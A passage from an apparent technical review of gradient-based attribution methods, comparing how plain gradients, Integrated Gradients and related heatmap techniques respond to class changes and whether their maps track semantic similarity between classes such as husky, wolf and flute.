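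Some of this opposition may come from the calculation instead. Rebuffi and colleagues' framework differentiates the training loss, which mixes the likely class's gradient into the unlikely class's map. If the three logit gradients of the earlier husky photograph are equally long and at right angles, the husky and flute logit maps have a cosine of 0, but the loss maps have a cosine of about −0.4. If they used the loss for this test too, moderately negative correlations needn't mean that the network has learned any opposition between the classes.

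Dropping the sign helps in another of their tests, the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on an object of the target class. On photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, the absolute gradient scored 86.6% with VGG16, compared with 76.8% for the summed gradient. With ResNet50, the scores were 83.9% and 80.0%. Each score is for the layer at which that method did best. Judging maps by whether they locate the object would therefore favor the absolute gradient, even though it can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

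To make any method more class-sensitive, Rebuffi and colleagues also propose training the network for a single small step towards the target class before computing each map. This weakened the correlation between the top and bottom classes' maps for nearly all methods, and the bottom class's map looked more random. They intended this, but it could harm a comparison of husky, wolf and flute. Each map would come from a slightly different network, and if the step makes the maps more random for every class that isn't in the picture, the wolf map may lose its resemblance to the husky map too.

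This test compares the most likely class with the least likely one, which is usually unrelated, so a low correlation shows only that unrelated classes have different maps. Testing semantic correspondence also requires the correlation with a related class. The second most likely class is often related, and the CASE test compares the top two classes. Comparing both correlations on the same pictures would at least show whether the top class's map is more similar to the second class's map than to the least likely class's map.

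### Plain gradients against Integrated Gradients

Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, ran the same test with Pearson correlation on ResNet50 and VGG16. They used images from PASCAL VOC and COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, so many show several objects. These are the averages over both datasets and both networks.

| Method | Correlation between top and bottom maps |
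|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.516 |
| Plain gradient | 0.461 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

RISE covers random parts of the picture and records how the score changes. By this measure, plain gradients are slightly more class-sensitive than Integrated Gradients, and both are far from the extremes. The test didn't include Input-times-Gradient.

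Li and colleagues count values near or below zero as good, while Rebuffi and colleagues look for values near zero. Neither target alone is right for semantic correspondence, which requires maps for similar classes to correlate more than maps for dissimilar ones. The husky and flute maps could have a correlation of 0.3 and still fit this pattern if the husky and wolf maps had a correlation of 0.8.

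The positive correlations for the two gradient methods are puzzling because Rebuffi and colleagues found negative ones for signed sums. Li and colleagues may have taken absolute values, which could explain the difference. Their formulas keep the sign, and they blame some of the methods' weaknesses on negative gradients, but they don't describe how they merged the colour channels. If the maps did keep their signs, a component shared by all classes could explain the positive correlations. For otherwise unrelated classes, a shared component 0.92 times as long as the class-specific component gives a cosine of 0.46.

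A low correlation can also come from noise that differs between the two maps. Li and colleagues call their test only a necessary check, so a method can pass it without being good. In their stability test, small changes to the picture altered plain gradients more than Integrated Gradients (0.168 compared with 0.116, where lower is more stable). This instability could explain part of the 0.055 gap in class sensitivity, although noise that both maps share wouldn't lower their correlation.

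Their other relevant experiment has clearer results. They cut objects out of COCO pictures and pasted them onto photographs of scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. An aeroplane pasted onto an iceberg should affect the object network's output but not the scene network's. They measured the average heatmap score inside the object's outline.

| Method and network | Object network | Scene network | Ratio |
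|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, ResNet50 | 0.090 | 0.019 | 4.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet50 | 0.076 | 0.029 | 2.6 |
| Plain gradient, VGG16 | 0.105 | 0.018 | 5.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, VGG16 | 0.079 | 0.031 | 2.5 |

Plain gradients again respond more. Li and colleagues also compared each scene with and without the pasted object. In about 0.5% of pictures for plain gradients and 11% to 12% for Integrated Gradients, the object's region scored higher in the scene network's map when the object was present. Multiplying by the pixel values may explain part of this, because a bright object raises the scores in its region even when the network makes little use of it.

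Changing the network is a bigger intervention than changing the target class, because two networks trained for different tasks have different Jacobians. The experiment therefore shows that heatmaps from both methods can reflect a large change in which input features matter. Husky and wolf heatmaps from the same network differ much less.

### Generated pictures with known evidence

In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows which pixels the network uses for each class, so similar heatmaps for two classes may be correct. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, avoided this problem by generating images with a separate patch of evidence for each class. They started from random noise and adjusted a small patch until a network trained on ImageNet predicted a chosen class. They then added a second patch for another class. The optimisation also penalised any effect of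 one class's patch on the other class's output.

When the target changes from the first class to the second, the map should move from one patch to the other. Khakzar and colleagues took the smaller of the two maps' scores at each pixel in both patches and summed these values. They then divided by the total score the two maps gave to the patches of their own target classes. The result is 0 if the map moves completely to the other patch and 1 if it stays the same.

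| Method | Two patches | One patch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.176 | 0.050 |

With two patches, Integrated Gradients does better than plain gradients, although Khakzar and colleagues describe both as switching only slightly. If the two maps have the same speckle and differ only in how strongly they mark each patch, the 0.344 for Integrated Gradients means that a patch scores about a third as much when it is the wrong one as when it is the right one. With plain gradients, it scores almost half as much.

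Two unrelated maps of normally distributed scores, with the signs dropped and no preference for either patch, would score fairly well here, at about 0.59. Plain gradients score 0.469, which is only modestly lower and so is weak evidence that the map follows the class. The 0.344 for Integrated Gradients is stronger evidence.

The one-patch test uses pictures that contain evidence for the first class only. For each picture and each of the two classes, Khakzar and colleagues compared the average score inside the patch with the average outside. They then correlated the results for the two classes across all pictures. A high correlation counts against a method, and Integrated Gradients does slightly worse than plain gradients on this test.

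This second score is hard to interpret. If the patch always stood out a tenth as much for the second class as for the first, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the method had correctly given the patch little attribution for the second class. The definition of irrelevance also suits some methods better than others. Khakzar and colleagues call a patch irrelevant to a class if removing it leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient at that patch can still be large. In a related test, they scored how much attribution each method gave to a patch irrelevant to the target class. Lower scores are better, and plain gradients got 0.835 while Integrated Gradients got 0.534.

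These pictures can't test semantic correspondence directly, because the optimisation discourages shared evidence. A husky patch that doesn't change the wolf output would have to omit most of what huskies and wolves have in common. It would be very useful to generate a husky patch without that restriction and measure how much of the wolf map and the flute map falls on it. If the patch raises the wolf output but not the flute output, a good method should give the patch a higher score in the wolf map than in the flute map.

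### A fixed pair of classes

Deng and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the maps for the same two classes on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with VGG19. The distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation. The classes were numbers 981 and 589, which are *ballplayer* and *hand blower* (a hair dryer) in the usual ImageNet list, and most of the pictures presumably showed neither.

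They give exact figures for a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Method | Average distance between class maps |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 7.18 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP-ε) | 6.88 |
| DeconvNet | 6.42 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 3.62 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.01 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.91 |

The test included neither Input-times-Gradient nor Integrated Gradients, but LRP-ε produces nearly the same heatmaps as Input-times-Gradient in a ReLU network when ε is small. The LRP-ε figures therefore suggest that Input-times-Gradient changes with the class about as much as the plain gradient does.

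They don't support a finer ranking, because the distances also depend on the scale of the maps. Two maps of unit length can't be more than 2 apart, so most of these distances come from longer maps.

Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, had a moderate average distance between its maps for two classes, but that average was misleading. On some pictures the two maps were practically the same. On others one class had a negative logit and its map was zero everywhere, which made the distance large. Deng and colleagues inspected individual pictures and concluded that the method is not class-sensitive. Averages could also mislead a study of semantic distance. If flute has a negative logit more often than wolf, and a method returns an empty map for negative logits, flute will seem further from husky for a reason unrelated to which pixels matter.

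### Four classes in one picture

It is unclear where a heatmap for the class "flute" should fall on a photograph that shows only a husky. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, an extension of their 2022 conference paper, used two-by-two grids of pictures from different classes. If a grid has a husky at the top left and a flute at the bottom right, each class's heatmap should mark its own cell. The score is the share of all positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. They tested the plain gradient, Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients, mainly on VGG19 and ResNet152, with pictures that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence.

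At the pixel level, all three methods performed poorly. Positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. A method that gave every class the same map would average exactly 0.25, because its four shares add up to 1. But a score near 0.25 doesn't prove that the maps are the same. A husky map and a flute map could have no positive pixels in common, yet each could have a quarter of its positive scores in every cell.

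A low score may also come from an accurate heatmap, because the network processes the whole grid and any cell can affect any class. In one grid, two cells show different kinds of dog. The network classified both pictures correctly on their own, but in the grid one dog's features influenced the score of the other dog's class. An accurate heatmap for that class therefore has to mark both dogs.

To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues built a control in which a class cannot depend on the other cells. They passed each of the four pictures through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own copy of the final classifier, so attribution to any other cell is certainly an error. All three gradient methods were almost perfect, since the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero.

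Gradient methods pass this control easily, but the result helps to interpret the ordinary grid. When the husky map marks the flute cell in that grid, the husky logit does respond to pixels in that cell. It remains unknown whether the response is strong enough to matter and whether the map's signs are reliable.

Grad-CAM failed the control. Rao and colleagues put the same class in the top left and bottom right cells and computed a map for the top left output. Grad-CAM marked both cells, although the bottom right one was disconnected from that output. It seems to mark whatever looks like the class, whether or not the network used it. Such a method could produce husky maps that mark wolves and ignore flutes, even if the network didn't use the wolves to compute its husky output. Putting a wolf in the disconnected cell would reveal this error.

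The ordinary grids could also be used to measure semantic correspondence. Rao and colleagues drew the classes at random, so most cells held unrelated things. With deliberately chosen neighbours, one could compare how much of a husky heatmap falls on a wolf with how much falls on a flute. The control version would show how much of the attribution on the wolf reflects a real effect of its pixels on the husky score.

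### Averaging over neighbouring pixels

Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients did badly on the grids largely because of noise. When Rao and colleagues blurred the finished maps, both methods scored much higher on VGG19. With the widest blur, Integrated Gradients located the right cell better than Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer.

For example, suppose a husky map has the scores (10, −9, 10, −9) for four pixels in the husky cell and (9, −10, 9, −10) for four pixels in the flute cell. The husky cell has 53% of the total positive score, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But the averages are 0.5 and −0.5, so after blurring, all the positive evidence is in the husky cell. Blurring a Saliency map would not help here, because Saliency discards the signs that let the noise cancel, and the absolute scores average 9.5 in both cells.

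In one of Rao and colleagues' pictures, the unblurred Input-times-Gradient map for a dog surrounded both the dog and a wolf beside it. After blurring, only the dog had positive scores. The individual pixels seemed to show evidence shared by these two similar classes, while the local averages separated the animals. Comparing husky and wolf maps could therefore lead to different conclusions at different scales, and a purely pixel-by-pixel distance may miss most of the information about the class.

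Blurring didn't help Input-times-Gradient on every network. It brought no systematic improvement on ResNet18 or on a VGG19 with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation shifts a layer's inputs to centre them on zero. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes the signs of individual contributions almost random and moves the real direction of the evidence into the biases, which Input-times-Gradient leaves out. Blurring did still improve Integrated Gradients on ResNet18. This is one of the few results that distinguish the two methods, and it favours Integrated Gradients for the many networks that use batch normalisation.

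Computing the maps at deeper layers instead of at the pixels had a similar effect to blurring. Rao and colleagues tested layers throughout seven networks, and both methods located the right cell better the deeper the layer. At the last convolutional layer they were about as good as Grad-CAM, but a map computed there explains only the small part of the network above that layer.

At the last layer, multiplying by the input also matters more than keeping the sign. A ResNet averages its features over all locations before the final classifier, so the gradient of a class's logit is the same at every location. The Saliency map is therefore flat for husky, wolf and flute, and keeping the sign wouldn't change that. Input-times-Gradient multiplies the gradient by the features at each location, so its map does vary. Apart from a constant factor, the map for class c at this layer is the weighted sum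 w_c · h at each location, so classes with similar weights get similar maps. If the similarity order of the classes is visible at this layer but not at the pixels, it was lost during backpropagation through the earlier layers.

### Why the rankings differ

| Test | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients | Which responds more to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom class, correlation | 0.461 | 0.516 | Plain gradient |
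| Object and scene networks, ratio | 4.7 and 5.8 | 2.6 and 2.5 | Plain gradient |
| Two generated patches | 0.469 | 0.344 | Integrated Gradients |
| One generated patch | 0.684 | 0.759 | Plain gradient |

On CIFAR-100, Integrated Gradients separated near classes from far ones and Saliency didn't. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result, which is based on the correlation between the maps of the top and bottom classes. Those classes are nearly always far apart in a taxonomy, so the correlation corresponds to the average distance between the maps of far classes, while the CIFAR-100 comparison measures how much that distance exceeds the one for near classes. Suppose Saliency puts the husky map 0.4 from both wolf and flute, while Integrated Gradients puts it 0.2 from wolf and 0.3 from flute. Saliency's maps then change more with the class, but only those of Integrated Gradients reflect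 similarity in meaning.

Integrated Gradients multiplies the input image into every map, which probably explains part of the ranking in the top and bottom test. This can make the maps of unrelated classes more alike without changing the order of the classes. Pearson correlation is also more sensitive to a few very bright pixels than the progressive binarisation used on CIFAR-100.

It is unclear in both experiments whether the heatmaps kept their signs. If only Saliency lost its signs on CIFAR-100, Integrated Gradients had an advantage there that it lacked in Li and colleagues' test, provided they treated both methods alike. The datasets also differ, because COCO photographs more often show evidence for two classes in different places, such as a cat on a bed, than CIFAR-100 images do.

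Integrated Gradients does better on the generated patches for another reason. The evidence for each class is in a separate place, and a method scores higher when it gives less weight to the other class's evidence. Averaging along the path seems to help with that. When only one patch is present, there is little else for both maps to highlight, and the advantage disappears.

Correlating the top and bottom maps from the CIFAR-100 study would be an easy way to check how much of the disagreement comes from the difference in question and how much from the difference in set-up. If Saliency is also the more class-sensitive method there, both rankings can hold for the same networks and pictures.

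### Transformers and image-text models

The experiments on gradient methods above mostly used convolutional networks, and Rao and colleagues name vision transformers as a next step. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch influence every other one through attention. Its class scores usually still come from a final linear layer, so the gradient is again Jᵀw_c and differs between classes only through the weights w_c. But the explanation for why blurring works is less certain to carry over, because it depends on the network's response to a region coming mainly from nearby pixels, and attention lets distant pixels affect that response too.

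Image-text models change the class weights themselves. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, turns a picture into a vector v(x) and a text into a vector t_c, and training makes matching pictures and texts similar. One can classify a photograph by comparing it with prompts such as "a photo of a husky" and "a photo of a flute". If all vectors have unit length, the score and its gradient are

s_c = v(x) · t_c

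∇s_c = Jᵀ t_c

where J now describes how the picture's vector responds to the pixels. The text vector has taken the place of the weight vector w_c. Unlike class weights trained on one-hot labels, texts with related meanings have similar vectors to begin with, so the husky and wolf heatmaps start with an advantage over the husky and flute heatmaps.

A model like CLIP already represents similarity between classes, so it would be less surprising if its heatmaps reflected that similarity than if an ordinary classifier's did. Failure would be more informative, because it would show that the heatmaps miss similarity the model represents. As with class weights, CLIP's own text vectors shouldn't be the only measure of semantic distance.

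Wording shared by all the prompts can add a common component to their text vectors. Suppose "a photo of a" contributes a part of length 3 to every text vector, and the class-specific parts have length 1, with a cosine of 0.8 between husky and wolf and 0 between husky and flute. Before J is applied, the full vectors have cosines of 0.98 and 0.90, so the husky heatmap may look nearly the same as both the wolf and flute heatmaps. Subtracting the prompts' average text vector before computing the gradient removes the common part without changing how the prompts rank for any picture.

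Prompts also allow comparisons that a fixed list of classes doesn't. "A photo of a husky" and "a picture of a husky dog" mean nearly the same thing, so the distance between their maps shows how much wording alone matters. If the wolf map is no further from the husky map than the paraphrase's map is, the model treats the two animals as interchangeable on that picture. One can also compare the husky map with maps for the broader classes *dog* and *animal* without training a new classifier.

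*Concept Visualization* (Giulivi and Boracchi, 2024) uses CLIP and WordNet to make heatmaps for general concepts such as *feline*. In the paper's example, a classifier built on CLIP and trained only on cats and dogs will probably label a tiger *cat*, and a heatmap for *feline* that marks both cats and tigers could explain why. Without using gradients, the method cuts the picture into overlapping patches of two sizes, compares each patch's vector with the vectors of WordNet definitions, and scores a concept by how highly it ranks among all WordNet concepts. For a general concept such as *fruit*, it takes the best match among the kinds of fruit below it in WordNet.

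That last step builds the taxonomy into the maps, because wherever *tiger* scores highly, *feline* must score at least as highly, whatever CLIP has learned about how they are related. The resemblance between the two maps is therefore not evidence of semantic correspondence. Comparing *tiger* with *lion* would be a better test, since neither is above the other in WordNet and their definitions enter the calculation separately. But this would only show how CLIP relates patches to definitions, and the three gradient methods could give a different answer for the same model.

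## Recovering known relations between classes, tasks and words from attributions

Researchers have also compared attributions with known relations, such as the WordNet hierarchy, the usefulness of one visual task for another, and English grammar. This tests semantic correspondence more directly than checking whether a map changes with the class. But most of these studies don't test relations between classes using heatmaps from a single image classifier.

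### Related labels for the same input

In *Quantitative and Ontology-Based Comparison of Explanations for Image Classification*, Ghidini, Perotti and Schifanella (2019) made heatmaps of one ladybug photograph for four labels. Their network, an Inception V3 trained on ImageNet, ranked *ladybug* first and *leaf beetle* second, and gave *trolley* and *crab* the lowest probabilities. Like the set of husky, wolf and flute, these labels include a related class and an unrelated one.

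The plain gradient maps were scattered, but for all four labels they concentrated on the insect and extended into its surroundings. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looked much the same. Only Grad-CAM and LIME gave clearly different maps for different labels. LIME hides segments of the picture and fits a linear model to the effect on the score.

Ghidini and colleagues judged this by eye and warn that maps that look alike may still differ numerically. They report no distances between the maps, so the example doesn't show whether the leaf beetle map was closer to the ladybug map than the trolley map was. The crab map would have been useful here because a crab is an arthropod, like a ladybug. A taxonomy therefore puts it between leaf beetle and trolley, even though it was one of the network's least likely labels.

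Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, compare maps for two related labels, using sound instead of pictures. Their network, which can give one recording several labels, labelled a violin recording both *violin* and *music*. Because violin playing is music, they expected the two maps to match. But in the *violin* map, attributions in the upper half of the frequencies had a positive total about 19 times the size of the negative total in the lower half. In the *music* map, the signs were reversed. Pooling seven violin recordings gave the same pattern.

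Closely related labels can thus have signed maps that largely oppose each other, even in a network where one label can gain probability without another losing it. The method may not be the cause, because the network may have learned to recognise music by its lower frequencies. Xu and colleagues made no map for an unrelated label, such as a barking dog. Such a map might have differed even more from the *violin* map.

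### WordNet distance between changing labels

Ghidini and colleagues used WordNet in a second experiment, with about 1,000 ImageNet pictures of tabby cats.

1. Compute a heatmap of the picture.
2. Mask the pixels gradually, starting with the highest scores.
3. Classify the masked picture after each step.
4. Measure how far the new label is from *tabby cat*, using Wu-Palmer similarity.

If the heatmap ranks the important pixels first, masking pixels in that order should soon move the label far from *tabby cat*. A change to *Siamese cat* counts as small and a change to *bus* as large. For each picture, Ghidini and colleagues plotted the label's distance against the share of masked pixels, so that an early, large change gives a small area under the curve. They then calculated the skewness of these areas for each method. Skewness is positive when most values are low and a few are much higher.

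| Method | Skewness |
|---|---|
| LRP | 1.032 |
| Plain gradient | 0.909 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.887 |
| RISE | 0.882 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.872 |
| LIME | 0.590 |

They take high skewness to mean that the average area is close to zero, but skewness describes a distribution's shape, not its position. The areas 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 have the same skewness (1.15) as 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, although the averages are 0.175 and 0.675. The ranking is therefore weak evidence without the averages, which the published table omits.

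Even with the averages, the experiment would only test how well a single map ranks the pixels. It uses WordNet to measure the distance between two labels that the network assigns, but it never compares the maps of two classes. A method could therefore score well even if its maps for *tabby cat* and *bus* were identical. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class, yet its score is close to the plain gradient's.

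Xu and colleagues also tracked how the network's label changes, but along the path of images that Integrated Gradients uses. They proposed Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and sharpens it step by step. They were concerned that a path starting from random noise can create shapes that aren't in the picture, whereas blurring only removes detail. If the images along the path look natural, the last wrong label before the network settles on the right one should be a plausible alternative.

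They tested this on 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 correctly classified pictures each. The last wrong label was on average 8.59 WordNet steps from the true one on the blurred path and 9.17 on the ordinary path from random noise. They checked whether the blurred path's advantage exceeded 0.25 steps, and the result was barely significant (t = 1.674, with a threshold of 1.660). The same figures imply a t of about 2.9 against a null hypothesis of no difference, so the advantage is probably real but small.

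For pictures of lemons, the ordinary path scored better than the blurred path on WordNet distance. The most frequent last wrong label was *jackfruit* on the ordinary path and *ping-pong ball* on the blurred path. A jackfruit is closer to a lemon in meaning, but a ping-pong ball looks more like one, so WordNet distance penalises a visually reasonable confusion.

This experiment suggests a way to compare class maps, though it doesn't compare them either. Suppose the husky logit is 0, 3 and 5 at the start, middle and end of the path, and the wolf logit is 0, 4 and 3. By completeness, the scores from the first half of the path add up to 3 for husky and 4 for wolf, and those from the second half add up to 2 and −1. Evidence that the two classes share is more likely to appear in the first half, so separate maps for each half could show whether the husky and wolf maps start out alike and then diverge.

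### Similar tasks and similar maps

Song, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*, compared heatmaps with a known structure, but the heatmaps came from different networks. They used 20 networks from the Taskonomy project, each trained for a different visual task, such as estimating depth, finding edges or naming objects. Taskonomy had measured how useful each network's features were for the other tasks, which took thousands of hours of computation.

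Song and colleagues gave all 20 networks the same set of about 1,000 pictures and computed one map for each network and picture. They measured the similarity between two networks as the cosine between their maps of the same picture, averaged over all pictures. For each task, they ranked the other networks by their similarity to that task's network and checked whether the top ones were among the five most useful for the task according to Taskonomy. With LRP maps of COCO photographs, about 85% of the top three networks were among those five, compared with less than a third for a random ranking.

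The similarity of the maps correlated with the similarity of the networks' features, with a Pearson correlation of 0.939 and a Spearman correlation of 0.660. If the calculation included each network's similarity to itself, those very high values would have inflated the Pearson figure, so the Spearman figure is probably the better guide.

Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Duality Diagram Similarity*, criticised the focus on the top few networks because it ignores their order and everything ranked below them. They used 200 images to calculate the rank correlation with Taskonomy's full ranking for each of 17 tasks, then averaged the results.

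| What they compared between networks | Average rank correlation with Taskonomy |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 0.605 |
| DeepLIFT maps | 0.681 |
| LRP maps | 0.682 |
| Features, by an earlier method | 0.777 |
| Features, by their own method | 0.862 |

The maps contain much of the known structure, but comparing the features directly recovers more of it and takes far less computation. Similarly, comparing the weight vectors of classes may recover a taxonomy better than comparing their heatmaps.

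The maps may still add information to the features. Song, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *DEPARA*, ranked networks by Input-times-Gradient maps, by which pictures have similar features in each network, or by both. Depending on the set of pictures, 68% to 78% of the top five networks were correct with maps alone, 65% to 78% with features alone, and 75% to 81% with both. On one of the three sets, adding the maps to the features made no difference.

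Saliency did worse than LRP in both groups' tests, and in the 2019 test it also generally did worse than Input-times-Gradient. Song and colleagues suggest that gradients alone don't fully reflect how relevant an input is to the output. Saliency might also have done worse because it discards the gradient's sign, or because of how Song and colleagues merged the maps. An encoder outputs many features, and their formula averages the map over all of them, which for Saliency means averaging the absolute values of the gradients. But they also report needing only one backward pass, which would give the absolute value of the averaged gradient. If two features have gradients of 2 and −2 at some pixel, the first procedure gives 2 and the second gives 0.

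In the notation used for classes, the averaged gradient is Jᵀw, where every entry of w is the same. The networks therefore share w and differ in their Jacobians J. Song and colleagues' result shows that heatmaps can reflect relations between such networks. It doesn't show that heatmaps can reflect the smaller differences between two classes of one network, such as husky and wolf, which share J and differ in their weights.

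### Why many pictures can succeed where one misleads

Song and colleagues found that task relations estimated from one or two pictures could contradict the known ones, and that combining more pictures made the results more reliable. The structure of these relations hardly changed when they varied the number of pictures from 100 to 2,000, and they consider a few hundred enough.

The earlier fur and markings example shows why this can work. The husky map was closer to the wolf map in photograph A but closer to the flute map in photograph B. The average cosine with the husky map over both photographs is 0 for wolf and −0.63 for flute, so wolf is the closer class. Averaging cancels the effects specific to each photograph's Jacobian and leaves the relation between the class weights.

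Averaging over enough pictures reveals even a weak tendency. Suppose the husky map's similarity to the wolf map is on average 0.05 higher than its similarity to the flute map, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between pictures. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a single picture gives the right order about 60% of the time, while an average over 100 independent pictures does so more than 99% of the time.

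Averaging removes only errors that vary from picture to picture. If discarding the sign makes husky look closer to flute than to wolf on most pictures, a larger sample will make the wrong order look more certain. Song and colleagues averaged similarities rather than maps, which matters because an average of many husky maps would mostly show where huskies tend to stand in photographs.

Success on average is also little help to someone looking at the heatmaps for a single picture. In the example with a 60% success rate, researchers studying 100 pictures would almost certainly find semantic correspondence, but a user comparing three heatmaps of one picture would see the wrong order 40% of the time.

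### Words grouped by their attributions

A language model that predicts the next word is also a classifier, with one class for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, grouped thousands of such classes by their attributions in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Their main method is a contrastive form of Input-times-Gradient. For a predicted word t and an alternative f, the score of input word i is

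x_i · (∂z_t/∂x_i − ∂z_f/∂x_i)

where x_i is the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary attribution usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". When the alternative is "crying", "dog" stands out instead, and when it is "walking", "stop" does.

Yin and Neubig chose the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as predicted words. They compared each one with 10,000 alternatives, the most frequent items in the vocabulary, across 500 sentences from Wikipedia. For each alternative, they joined the attributions from all 500 sentences into one list, and a clustering algorithm grouped alternatives with similar lists. The table shows some of the words in three of the clusters.

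| Predicted word | Alternatives in one cluster | Nearest word vectors to the first alternative |
|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | her, he, they, we |
| man | fruit, ship, acid, glass | fruits, meat, flower, tomato |
| page | tabs, icons, doors, teeth | tab, apps, files, websites |

The clusters follow grammar more than subject matter. *Fruit* and *acid* share little meaning, but neither can be the person who did something, so similar context rules them out when the right word is *man*. For *black*, one cluster contained mostly colours and another mostly nationalities and places. Attributions can reflect several kinds of relation, and a single taxonomy would not cover all of them.

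GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent words in the input and to score the next word. The right-hand column therefore lists classes with similar weights, and the clusters appear to contain structure that the weights alone don't show. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because each cluster is a broad group and Yin and Neubig list its most frequent members, while the neighbours are only the few closest words. Clustering the word vectors in the same way would be a better control.

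Other clusters are less convincing. For the predicted words *back* and *five*, the published examples consist largely of very common words, such as *the*, *to* and *a*. Yin and Neubig also found no clusters that separate singular from plural pronouns. They don't score the clusters against known word classes, so readers can judge them only from selected examples.

### What the contrast contributes

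The contrast may have contributed nothing to the Input-times-Gradient clusters. A contrastive attribution is the predicted word's attribution minus the alternative's, so the predicted word cancels when one alternative's contrastive attribution is subtracted from another's, and the distance between them is the same as without the contrast. Suppose the predicted word is *he*, and the ordinary attributions are (5, 1) for *he*, (1, 4) for *she* and (4, 0) for *fruit*. The contrastive attributions are then (4, −3) for *she* and (1, 1) for *fruit*. The distance between *she* and *fruit* is 5 in both cases.

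The clustering algorithm, k-means, normally uses such distances, so Yin and Neubig would have found the same clusters without any contrast, unless they rescaled the attributions first, which they don't mention. This makes the result more relevant to ordinary class heatmaps, because it suggests that signed Input-times-Gradient attributions already contain the relations. The cancellation doesn't occur with their other method, which sums absolute values after subtracting.

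Contrast did help find the evidence for a particular choice. Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", and marked the word that determines the correct choice, here "Katherine". They scored each attribution as one divided by the rank it gave that word, so 1 is perfect. For pronoun gender, contrast raised the average for Input-times-Gradient from 0.47 to 0.79, compared with 0.72 for random attributions. But when a noun had to agree with the word directly before it, as in "this mouse", contrast lowered the average from 0.98 to about 0.5. Across the grammatical patterns they tested, contrast tended to help more when the determining word was further away.

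Ten graduate students also guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary Input-times-Gradient and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The gain from contrast is small, but the task was hard because GPT-2 had got half of the examples wrong.

### The same test for image classes

None of these studies grouped the classes of an image classifier by their heatmaps and compared the groups with a taxonomy. Yin and Neubig's procedure would need few changes to do this. One would compute signed maps for all 100 CIFAR-100 classes on the same 500 pictures, join each class's maps into one list, and cluster the lists. Clustering the class weights in the same way would show whether the heatmaps add any information beyond the weights.

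Perotti and colleagues already have the maps needed for a clustering but not all the distances, because they compared each map only with the correct class's map. They would also need, for example, the distance between the *wolf* and *fox* maps for an image of a maple.

For another comparison, Ghidini and colleagues suggest explaining a broader class, such as *cat*, by targeting all the cat breeds at once. For a signed method applied to logits, the result is the sum of the breeds' maps. One could check whether the *tabby cat* map is closer to the sum for the other cat breeds than to the sum for the same number of vehicles. Adding up the maps of several classes should also reduce noise specific to any one class. They also mention explaining why a picture shows a tabby and not a Siamese, which requires a contrastive method for images.

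The results of either test could depend on the choice of pictures. A random sample of 500 CIFAR-100 pictures would include only about five of wolves and five of foxes, so the similarity between the two classes' lists would mostly come from pictures of other things. A second run on only wolf and fox pictures would show whether the two classes' maps also agree when one of the animals is present.

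## Showing what separates two similar classes

When heatmaps follow semantic similarity, the husky and wolf maps of the same photograph look nearly the same, so neither helps explain why the network preferred husky to wolf. A contrastive explanation instead attributes the difference between the two classes' scores to the input pixels. All three gradient methods can produce one without changing the network.

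### Subtracting one logit from the other

The simplest contrastive explanation treats z_husky − z_wolf as the output to explain. Its gradient is

∇(z_husky − z_wolf) = g_husky − g_wolf = Jᵀ(w_husky − w_wolf)

Subtracting one class's logit gradient from another's cancels any component that all classes share. The difference between two logits equals the log of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities for every picture must therefore have the same contrastive gradient, so Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to single logit gradients doesn't apply to it.

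For Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the contrastive map can be made by subtracting the wolf map from the husky map, provided both were computed with the same settings. This works because the steps these methods add to the gradient preserve subtraction. It also works for Saliency if the map keeps the gradient's sign.

In the earlier linear model, the Input-times-Gradient maps were (2, 2, 0, −1) for husky and (2, 1, 0, −1) for wolf. Their cosine similarity is 0.95, but their difference is (0, 1, 0, 0), so husky's higher logit comes entirely from the second pixel. The difference sums to 1, the gap between the husky logit of 3 and the wolf logit of 2. For Integrated Gradients, completeness guarantees that the difference between the two maps sums to the change in the logit gap from the baseline to the picture.

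The subtraction has to come before any rescaling. If each of these maps is first divided by its length, the difference becomes (−0.15, 0.26, 0, 0.07). The first pixel then seems to favour wolf and the last one husky, although each contributes the same amount to both logits.

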